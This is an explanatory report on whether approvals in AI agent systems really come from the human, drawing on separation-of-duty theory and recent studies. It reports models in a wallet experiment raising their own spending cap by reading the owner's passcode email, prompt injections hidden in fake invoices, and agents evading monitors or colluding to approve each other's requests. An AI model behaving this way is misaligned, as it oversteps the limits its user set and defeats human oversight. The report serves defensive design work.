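# How to ensure that an approval comes from the human when an AI agent shares the user's computer

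## What is a human approval, and what would it mean to forge one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Many agents now run on a person's own computer, where they open files, send email and use ordinary applications. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so most agents ask for the person's permission before the riskier ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 agent systems in production use, 15 of which rely on some form of approval during a run. The approval is useful only if it comes from the person, but an agent that sees the same screen, presses the same buttons and reads the same inbox may be able to approve its own actions.

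### The agent, the harness and the gate

A computer-use agent operates software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* announced such a feature for Claude models in March 2026. According to Anthropic's help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a direct connection to the service it needs, such as Gmail, then a browser, and uses the screen last because clicking through desktop applications is slower and more error-prone. When it uses the screen, it works from screenshots, so it can see whatever the user has left open. There is no sandbox (an enforced boundary around what a program can access) between Claude and the user's applications.

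The model inside such an agent runs nothing itself. It sends a request, for instance to read a particular file, and a second program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. Anthropic says of its programming agent that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." According to Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, a harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, manage what the model gets to read, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys.

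Macedo's last condition matters most here. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that guidance in an agent's instructions is only text the model reads, and that a mandatory check must be enforced outside the model's discretion. So although a model may well comply when a user writes "always ask me before paying anyone", that instruction is not a mandatory check. An approval gate is one. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mechanism that lets an agent's action proceed only after a human approves it.

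Approval gates rarely stop every action for human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the harness first refuses any action that matches a list of dangerous ones, then allows any that matches a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to the human. An action's place on these lists depends on whether it can be undone and how much damage it would do.

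The pause itself is simple machinery. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, breaks it into four steps:

1. The run records an interruption instead of executing the action.
2. It returns the pending request along with its own saved state.
3. The developer's application approves or rejects the request.
4. The same run resumes from the saved state.

LangChain, which makes the LangGraph library for building agents, describes the last step in more detail. A paused run waits indefinitely until some program calls it again with a value. In the simplest case, that value is "true" for yes or "false" for no.

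The software treats that value as the approval. A bare "true" doesn't identify who gave it, and it may not have come from a person. OpenAI's guide allows the answer to come from "a person or policy". In Claude Code's auto mode, the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, a separate model reviews most actions in the user's place.

### One invoice, from inbox to bank

Suppose the owner of a bakery tells her agent to pay the flour mill. The agent opens her inbox and finds the mill's invoice for $1,240, due Friday, with an account number at the bottom. The model outputs a request to pay, containing the mill's name, the account number, the amount and the date. The harness checks its rules, finds that payments need approval, and holds the request. A box appears on her laptop with a line of text ("Pay the flour mill $1,240?") and two buttons. She clicks Approve. The harness receives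 "true" and resumes the run, and the request goes to the bank, which moves the money.

Anthropic advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts and has trained Claude to avoid transferring funds, though it admits that these safeguards are imperfect. Coinbase and Circle, by contrast, both offer wallets that an agent can spend from.

To establish that the owner approved this payment, one has to know who answered, what the box showed, and what ran.

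*Who answered?* The box appeared on a screen that the agent can also see. The harness received a signal that a button had been pressed, but on most computers things other than a person's finger can also cause that signal. Breckenridge and colleagues note that, for harness-based gates in general, the approval is just a signal from code on the same machine.

The text in the approval box may come from the harness or the agent. If the harness built it from the request, the name and amount shown match the request. If the agent wrote it, the owner read the agent's description of what it was about to do. Even accurate text can omit the detail that matters. The owner's box showed the mill's name, but the bank uses the account number to direct the payment.

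*What ran?* The request sat in storage between the click and the payment, and the bank acted on whatever the harness sent afterwards. Even without tampering, circumstances can change in that time, so LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long wait. It is worse if the request itself changes, because the owner's approval then carries over to a payment she never saw. An approval can also cover more than one action. Anthropic says that Claude Code offers a lasting "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow.

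A satisfactory answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. The owner might see an accurate description and click the button herself, but the money might still go to a different account. Or the payment might match the description exactly, even though the owner wasn't in the room to approve it.

### The agent's reach, and a test for approvals

How much of this an agent could interfere with depends on its reach, which is everything it can read, write or operate. Kodathala and colleagues write the reach of an agent A as Reach(A) and define it broadly. It includes the agent's memory, every tool it can invoke, every output it reads, the chat in which it talks to the user, the computer it runs on, and any credential stored there.

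The list covers what the agent is able to do, regardless of what it has done or been told to do. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run. An agent can also reach beyond the permissions a user remembers granting. For example, according to Anthropic's help page, clicking a link in an email program may open Chrome even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Claude can be prevented from seeing the Chrome window, but the link still opens.

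A sandbox limits what a program can reach, while an approval gate requires permission before the program takes certain actions. Gertler and colleagues treat the two separately because one can fail while the other works. A properly isolated program can still destroy something inside its workspace without permission, and even the most cautious approval rule cannot contain a program that has escaped its isolation.

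Kodathala and colleagues derive their test for approvals from login security. Requiring a second proof of identity on top of a password helps only if a thief who gets the password cannot also get the second proof. If someone types both a password and a one-time code into the same fake web page, the code adds no protection. European payment rules also require the code to be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer, so that changing either invalidates it. Applied to agents, the test is that compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must be bound to exactly the action that executes.

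Independence therefore depends on what the agent can reach. A signing key may be out of the agent's reach on the owner's phone, but it gives no independence on the laptop where the agent runs. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's own chat fails the first part of the criterion. An approval that names a session or a tool but omits the exact details of the action fails the second part.

A system could tie the owner's approval to an exact payment and execute that payment, while her screen described something else. Kodathala and colleagues count this as a failure too, because she approved a description and not the action. They address it with a separate property, which requires trusted code to produce the display from the action itself.

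They also list six weaknesses, any one of which disqualifies an approval mechanism. Each relates to one of the questions about the invoice.

| Weakness | What it means | Question it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The agent can observe or reconstruct an accepted answer | Who answered? |
| Forgeable | The agent can compute an accepted answer without the user | Who answered? |
| Answerable | The answer travels over a channel within the agent's reach | Who answered? |
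| Overlayable | The agent can influence what the user sees, other than through the action itself or in a space marked as untrusted | What was shown? |
| Substitutable | An answer given for one action lets a different one execute | What ran? |
| Replayable | One answer causes two executions, or an execution in another session | What ran? |

They use "forgeable" narrowly. In the ordinary sense, a forged approval is any approval the system accepts that the human did not give, and all six weaknesses can lead to one. For example, if the bank pays the mill twice after one click, the owner did not approve the second payment.

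### Why a helpful agent counts as an adversary

Security engineers use "adversary" to describe a role in the analysis, without implying a motive. In Kodathala and colleagues' analysis, the agent can choose every action and every word of its explanations. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls the user's whole computer. They admit that this is a strong assumption and that ordinary software defences are effective in many cases, but they adopt it because agents are getting deeper access to people's machines and some have already escaped their sandboxes. The assumption is easier to accept after seeing how an agent built to help can become an adversary.

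An agent can forge an approval by mistake. Sherwood News reported that Operator, an early browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, made a consequential mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, in 13% of the 100 sample tasks OpenAI tested it on. Agents have improved since, but one that clicks through an approval box because it mistakes it for another window to close does as much harm as one that forges the approval deliberately.

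Prompt injection is another. An attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who uses invisible text in a CV to tell the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* he argues that the weakness may never go away completely, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for them. He advises relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. An approval gate could be one of them, provided the model cannot give the approval itself.

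Attackers already hide instructions for AI agents in fake invoices. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in early October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at people and AI assistants at once. Later that month, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reported that the messages looked like familiar fraud to people but carried a hidden instruction for any agent that read them. The bakery's agent has to read the inbox to find the mill's invoice, so it would read a message like that too.

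The remaining way, which needs neither a mistake nor an attacker, is for the agent to have misaligned goals, meaning that it pursues something other than what its user wants. In the everyday form, the agent pursues the task past the limits the user set. Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten models invoices to pay that exceeded a spending cap. With no attacker present, nine of the ten raised the cap without the human's approval in at least one of twenty runs, which a gate designed only against outside attackers would have missed.

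### Signatures, passkeys and attestation

The stronger defences use a few tools from cryptography. One is the digital signature, which uses a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone alters the message after it is signed, and nobody without the private key can practically make a signature that passes.

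A passkey is a private key stored on a person's device, such as a phone. To get an approval, a service sends the device new data, called a challenge, which the device signs after a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. Each signature is valid only for that service and that challenge, so a program can't use earlier approvals it has observed to produce the next one. An important weakness is that the device doesn't display the challenge it signs, so the person sees only what the web page shows.

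Attestation is used earlier, when the service first learns of a key. It is signed evidence from the device about where the key was made and which software controls it. Without it, the bakery's bank could not tell from a new public key whether the matching private key is stored on the owner's phone or in a file on the laptop, where the agent could use it. Google and Apple both provide attestation for their phones.

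### Forged approvals and careless ones

None of these tools makes the user read what she approves. The bakery owner may get thirty approval boxes a day and click Approve on all of them, a habit that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue. If one box is for a fraudulent invoice and describes it accurately, her approval is careless but still genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such rubber-stamping out of their analysis, and Kodathala and colleagues exclude cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the display describes truthfully.

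Forgery and carelessness need different remedies. To counter forgery, designers can move the owner's answer out of the agent's reach and tie it to one action, and they can often prove that this works under stated assumptions. To counter carelessness, they can make interruptions fewer and clearer, but whether that works depends on how people respond. A false description of the action belongs with forgery. The owner's click is real, but she never agreed to the payment that went out, and more attention would not have helped her if every word in the approval box was wrong. The remedy is a display that the agent cannot write to.

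The difference also shows when an auditor reviews the payment months later. The auditor can use the owner's public key to verify that the owner's phone signed for $1,240 to a particular account. But the owner saw those details only if the page displayed them accurately, and the record doesn't show whether she read them.

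## Can current agents operate the screens on which approvals appear?

Current agents can read the approval box on the bakery owner's laptop and click either of its buttons. Standard tests of computer use involve much harder tasks, and on the best-known one the top systems now finish more tasks than people did. The most direct evidence on whether an agent would approve its own request comes from the experiment in which Breckenridge and colleagues gave models invoices that exceeded a spending cap.

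### How an agent uses a screen

An agent works through a screen in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes it roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task and, when the model asks for one, a screenshot.
2. The model chooses an action, such as a left click at a certain point, and returns it as structured text.
3. The harness carries out that action on the computer.
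4. The harness reports the result, usually with a new screenshot, and the model decides what to do next.

The loop continues without the user until the model stops asking for actions or the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns.

Claude has 17 actions. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as dragging, scrolling, typing or holding down a key. The zoom action captures one part of the display at full resolution, which lets the model read small text. The model gives positions in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. To press Approve in the bakery's box, it would return a left click with the button's coordinates, and the harness would perform the click.

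OpenAI supports a similar set of actions, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write a short program that moves the mouse and presses the keys. The harness then runs the program, which can contain many actions and the conditions for taking each. With either method, the operating system receives software-generated clicks, and most applications respond to them as they would to clicks from a physical mouse.

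Some harnesses also give the model an accessibility tree, a structured description of a window's contents, which operating systems provide for screen readers. It lists buttons and text fields by name, so the model can find "Approve" without recognising it in a picture. A designer can't just leave the button out of the tree, because blind users need to find it there too.

Speed matters as well as accuracy, because Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order. A single batch can complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the batch. A harness that asked the bakery owner only between batches might ask after it had already sent the payment.

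### Scores on desktop tasks

The usual measure of computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks in real applications, with scripts that check the agent's results. When it came out, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. The models mostly had trouble finding the right place on the screen and knowing how the software worked.

The team repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% that month, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. By August 2026 the top system had reached 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%. The top score is about 18 points above the human figure. That figure predates the repairs, so the comparison is rough, but the repairs alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

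The median task in the set takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interprets a near-perfect score as the ability to carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. That is a modest ability by the standards of office work, but answering an approval box is simpler than most of the tasks in the set. Models have also improved at finding the right control on a crowded screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill using professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

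Longer tasks are still difficult for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expenses claim in one task, the agent has to follow a guide to an old reimbursement website, match receipts in an inbox against bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. Two people completed each task before it entered the benchmark, so all of them are possible, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users would succeed.

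The benchmark has two scores. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint (about 27 per task), while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, publishes a leaderboard called *Computer Use*. The table shows each model's best run on it as of early December 2026.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
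|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the best model at the June launch) | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The best completion rate has more than doubled in about five months. The size of the gain is uncertain because the leaderboard also lists a run of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting that completed only 31.4% of tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, warns that two releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. On the part of the benchmark that works without internet access, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a partial score of 72.6%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%.

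The newest models have scores on a related test of professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. The test is a weaker measure of how well agents operate a screen, because they may also use commands and code, and only about a third of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

The unfinished half of these long tasks shouldn't reassure anyone, because the models that *OSWorld 2.0* examined rarely failed at clicking. They lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Answering an approval box doesn't require such sustained work. An agent that loses track of constraints may also lose track of "always ask me before paying anyone", so these failures are a reason to want an approval gate.

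The same analysis found that some agents depend little on the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface. Making the Approve button hard for an agent to click therefore addresses only one of the ways it can act.

### Tests meant to keep programs out

Websites sometimes test whether a visitor is a person before allowing an important action. The familiar test is the CAPTCHA, in which the visitor copies distorted letters or picks out the photographs that contain a bus. Other tests run in the background and use mouse movements and details of the connection to make an estimate.

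Desktop benchmarks don't measure how well agents get past such tests. OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 self-hosted websites, partly to keep anti-bot blocks from affecting the results. The first version used live sites, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions that an agent may score lower because a site identifies it as a bot. A real website might therefore still block an agent that scores 90% on a desktop benchmark.

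Breckenridge and colleagues say that protection is weakening. They cite research on AI agents that collect data from websites, but did not test the protection themselves. They also say banks can't distinguish the agents that customers have authorised from rogue ones. Some banks now block agents altogether or give them read-only access to accounts.

A puzzle can protect an approval only if almost everyone can solve it and programs can't. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, suggest how quickly that gap can close. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI changed two settings for that run, and ARC-AGI-3 isn't a security test, so the result doesn't give a pass rate for any CAPTCHA. Still, I don't expect a puzzle to keep agents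 out for long.

Even a perfect test would show only that a person was present. The bakery owner might solve a CAPTCHA when she logs in to her bank in the morning, and her agent might then work in the same logged-in browser all afternoon. World, a project that issues digital credentials to people after scanning their irises, offers software that holds an agent's action until someone uses such a credential to prove they are human. Breckenridge and colleagues object that the World app shows a description the agent wrote and that nothing ties the proof to that description, so the service cannot tell what the person agreed to.

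### Ten models and a spending cap

Circle's wallets for agents hold USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. The owner can cap how much the agent spends, and changing the cap requires a one-time passcode that Circle emails to the owner. The passcode confirms the owner's approval only if nobody else, including the agent, can read the owner's inbox.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested what happens when the agent can read it too, as is common for personal agents. They gave each agent an email tool, a web browsing tool and a wallet containing 10 USDC, with a cap of 0.01 USDC a day. The inbox held three invoices for 0.01 USDC each, so paying one would use up the day's cap. The task was to pay the invoices and did not mention a cap. The agent had standing instructions to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints.

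Each of the ten models had 20 runs with no attacker involved. Nine of them raised their own cap at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to, and instead paid what the cap allowed and told the user which invoices remained.

The agents didn't necessarily hide what they did. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily cap to 5 USDC, 500 times the original, to make payments totaling three cents. It then told the user what it had done and offered to reverse it. Such honest reports are useful, but the owner receives them only after the money has been spent.

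Two other versions also used 20 runs per model. In one, an attacker's email encouraged the agent to raise the cap, and seven models did so at least once, fewer than with no attacker. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes recognised the email as a probable prompt injection and became more careful. In the other, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, and an attacker impersonated the user by email. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did this often and Gemini 2.5 Flash did it once, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

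### Ability and inclination

Breckenridge and colleagues found that the rates in the wallet results varied between models and between runs of the same model, with no strong relation to capability. A designer therefore can't reliably use capability to tell which models to worry about. Claude Opus 5.5 almost certainly could have raised the cap, since much weaker models did so with the same tools, but it was not inclined to.

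OpenAI tested models' computer use on tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at operating a computer than its predecessor, but misbehaved far less. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal from an automatic reviewer, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible without evading it.

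These encouraging results make a forged approval less likely, but they are a weak basis for an approval gate. A model with a 10% chance of raising its cap in each run would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without doing so. The inclination to raise the cap can also differ between models. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a user might run an agent that respects the cap, switch to a different model, and only then discover that the gate could never have stopped either one. This inclination can also be hard to detect in advance. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring.

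An agent can cause harm without being inclined to break a rule. In a safety check for *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk.

### What the wallet experiment can support

The experiment tested one company's wallet in one setup. The agents used email and wallet tools, so the experiment didn't test whether they would click an approval box on a screen. They were told they were running "autonomously without human supervision", which may have made some of them more likely to act alone. The sums were tiny, and a model might be less likely to go ahead with $1,240 than with a cent. So nine out of ten is not a reliable estimate of the share of models that would approve the flour mill's payment.

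The passcode gate was designed on the assumption that whoever entered the code was the owner. Ordinary models entered it during an ordinary task, and even one such run is enough to disprove that assumption. Breckenridge and colleagues argue that the weakness is not specific to Circle or to email, since other agent wallets use similar designs. They tested only Circle's, but the reasoning applies to any gate whose answer the agent can obtain.

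Together with the desktop scores, this limits what three checks can show about the bakery's payment. A click on Approve doesn't show that the owner clicked, because her agent can click too. A correct code shows only that a person or program read the inbox. A passed CAPTCHA is better evidence of a person for now, but it can't show that the owner agreed to this payment, and the puzzle gives less protection with each generation of models.

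The researchers told Circle about their results in September 2026, and Circle added a warning to its documentation telling users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the passcodes, and to enter the codes themselves. Breckenridge and colleagues call this sensible but note that it makes the user responsible for keeping the agent out of that inbox. The bakery owner would find that awkward, since her agent needs her inbox to find the mill's invoice. She would have to receive her codes at another address and never open that address's inbox on the laptop she shares with the agent.

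## Why must the party that approves differ from the party that asks?

Businesses restricted who could approve a payment long before they had computers. An employee who orders goods usually doesn't also sign the cheque for them, because someone with both jobs could pay a friend for goods that never arrive. Accountants call this rule separation of duty, and it means that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by MIT computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, describes how a computer could enforce it. Military computer security was then mostly about keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error and needed different rules.

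### The Clark–Wilson model

The model protects *constrained data items*, the records whose correctness matters, such as a ledger, a stock list or a file of orders. All other data is unconstrained, including anything a user types in.

Two kinds of program work on the constrained data. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that the records are valid, for instance that the accounts balance. A *transformation procedure* changes the records and must take them from one valid state to another. This procedure is the computer's version of a *well-formed transaction*, which lets users change data only in ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a bookkeeper who records a cheque in the cash account must make a matching entry in another account, or the books won't balance.

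The model has nine rules. People apply the five certification rules (C1 to C5), mostly by inspecting programs and lists before anyone uses them. The computer applies the four enforcement rules (E1 to E4) while it runs. The table keeps the paper's order, in which later rules build on earlier ones.

| Rule | In plain words |
|---|---|
| C1 | The integrity verification procedures must really detect invalid records. |
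| C2 | Each transformation procedure must leave valid records valid. A security officer lists the records it may work on. |
| E1 | Only these procedures may change constrained data, and only the records listed for them. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which records, and refuses everything else. |
| C3 | Someone must check that this list keeps the right duties apart. |
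| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a procedure. |
| C4 | Every procedure must record enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, in a log that only allows additions. |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must turn it into valid records or reject it, whatever the input. |
| E4 | Only someone who may certify a procedure can change the lists attached to it, and that person may not run it. |

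C5 applies to the flour mill's invoice because the invoice arrives by email, so anyone could have written it. A procedure should check the account number before it enters the payment records.

### A purchase split between employees

Clark and Wilson illustrate the model with a purchase. The company authorises an order, records that the goods arrived, records that the invoice arrived, and authorises payment. The last step should happen only after the other three. An employee who could do all four could order flour from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery and send the payment to himself. His records would agree with one another, so only the missing flour would reveal the fraud.

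Rule E2 blocks him. To keep ordering, receiving and paying apart, the company's list might contain three entries, each naming a user, a procedure and the records involved:

- (buyer, authorise order, order file)
- (storekeeper, record receipt, order file and stock list)
- (accountant, authorise payment, order file, stock list and ledger)

If the buyer tries to authorise a payment, the system finds no entry that pairs him with that procedure and refuses. E2 also depends on other rules. The system would enforce even a bad list, so C3 requires someone to check that the buyer doesn't hold all three entries. E3 keeps him from signing in as the accountant, and E4 keeps him from adding an entry for himself.

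Separating the roles also brings in people who know different things. The storekeeper has seen the sacks, so his entry is evidence that the recorded flour exists.

Collusion defeats the separation of duties. If the buyer, the storekeeper and the accountant agree to share the money, each of them runs only the procedure that the list allows, so the system doesn't stop them. Clark and Wilson accept this limit. They note that auditors routinely certify a system as correct on the assumption that nobody has colluded, and that separating duties has still worked well against fraud in practice. They suggest choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on being picked together.

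### Two keys, and a voucher that remembers names

An older and more general principle is separation of privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains with a lock. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Those dangers match the three ways a helpful agent can become an adversary: a mistake, a prompt injection and a misaligned goal. The protection is lost if the bakery owner's agent can both request a payment and press Approve, because the agent then holds both keys.

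Clark and Wilson's list gives a *static* separation, fixed in advance. Their buyer can never authorise a payment, even for an order that somebody else placed. A *dynamic* separation lets one person do either job, as long as they don't do both for the same purchase. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, introduced a notation for this. Each record has an expression attached that lists the steps it must go through and who may carry out each one. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a voucher for a cheque:

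prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

As people complete the steps, the system replaces their roles with their names. After Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the expression reads:

prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk

Tom is a clerk, and clerks can issue cheques. But his name is already on this voucher as its preparer, and the system requires a different person for each step, so it blocks him from issuing the cheque. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

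Sandhu borrowed the idea from paper forms, where signatures record the form's history. He adds that a computer must record user identities "with guaranteed correctness". His scheme can tell users apart only by these identities, and he complains that commercial access-control products of the time couldn't record them that reliably.

### When the agent uses its owner's name

The same is true of Clark and Wilson's rules, which act on the user identity that E3 authenticates. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *principal* for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and which it can therefore hold accountable. They also define a *protection group*, a principal that several individuals may use. The owner's account on the bakery's laptop resembles a protection group once her agent runs under it.

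Suppose the laptop applied Sandhu's rule to the flour mill's payment. When the agent prepares the payment, the laptop records the owner's name because the agent is using her account. The owner then clicks Approve. If the rule requires two different names, the laptop rejects her approval. If it doesn't, the laptop accepts her click but would also accept the agent's. No version of the rule works here, because the laptop doesn't record whether the owner or the agent acted.

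Current agents mostly leave the problem unsolved. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over intact, none of them for identity and privilege, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent has no principal of its own, so a user's request, a web page and a downloaded file can all lead to actions with the user's full authority. Starting a second agent doesn't add a second party, because in the three programming agents they tested, helpers inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. The arrangement also conflicts with C4, because the agent's tools can modify the files that hold its transcript.

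The study leaves out computer-use agents, but an agent that clicks inside its owner's session is in no better position, because the applications it operates have only the owner's login to identify who is acting.

An agent in this position is the confusable deputy David C described. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Norm Hardy's 1988 account of such a program, which "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep them apart. An agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever page, file or tool description it last retrieved.

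Organisations have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals. The others run them on shared keys or credentials inherited from people.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Much of the 2026 work on the problem begins by giving the agent its own identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that unless a system can name, authenticate and revoke an agent separately, later checks cannot determine whose authority the agent is using. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the idea among its principles and recommends that each agent have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time.

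A name identifies who is acting, but the payment also needs a record of who sent the agent and for what purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes two credentials. One is the agent's own identity, which lasts only minutes before the system automatically renews it. The other is a delegation that names the human, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry time. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can pass on only part of what the delegation allows. The bakery's agent would then identify itself to the bank and present proof that the owner had sent it to pay the mill.

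*SoulAuth* (2026) goes further and separates the agent's identity from any human account. It proposes that a long-lived agent should remain recognisable as the same subject even after its passwords, sessions and software change. It does not claim that such an agent is conscious or a legal person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also separates human principals from AI agents in its formal model.

Ordinary operating systems can supply part of this. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests mapping each agent to a stable principal in Linux, so that Linux records what the agent owns and does. But Linux identities describe users and processes. They don't represent that an agent is acting for someone towards a specific goal, and they can't easily limit the details of an action. A separate account could keep the agent out of the owner's files, but couldn't by itself restrict it to paying the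 flour mill at most $1,240.

Rule E2 works again when the agent and the owner have separate identities. The list can let the agent prepare a payment and reserve approval for the owner. But these restrictions apply only to the agent's credentials. They don't stop the agent from using the owner's credentials, which may be saved in a browser that the agent can operate.

### Giving the agent only some of the steps

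Other designs concentrate on the steps themselves. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon in which whoever can author an effect may not also authorise it. The paper's simplest example is a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. An agent may edit it, but only a human can "bless" it for use, and any later edit withdraws the blessing. An agent can also give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself, which comes close to rule E4. Eisenach and colleagues proved that last property in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof covers the records that agents can write, and its usefulness depends on which permissions the human grants. L3M's broadest permission includes an unrestricted command line, which the confinement guarantees do not cover.

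*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) applies a milder form of E4. The system, which helps scientists run computing workflows, lets its agents edit files in the user's project folders freely. It always asks the user before they write elsewhere in the home folder, because those writes could alter the agent's own permissions. Clark and Wilson would have forbidden the agent from changing its permissions at all. Asking first is a reasonable substitute if the agent can't answer for the user.

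Telling the model itself to require approval, instead of using a separate approver, can fail. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, then had them judge a set of proposed actions. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. One model treated the bare request "please execute this" as approval and permitted all of them.

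Jing's alternative separates four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate decides which may run, an executor runs those, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is ordinary code with fixed rules, and when those rules require a human's approval, silence counts as a refusal. In Jing's benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Part of the drop came from the operating system's sandbox, without which 30.8% of the attacks would have succeeded.

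Collusion is a bigger worry with agents than with employees. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, separation of duty works because people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing requests through one another. Jing's tests assume that agents don't collude, much as the auditors' certificates did. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) attaches a similar condition to its design, in which agents propose and a policy engine decides. The engine's decisions are independent only if something other than the agent supplies or confirms the facts it uses. If the engine relies on the agent to tell it that a payee is an approved supplier, the agent has in effect made the decision.

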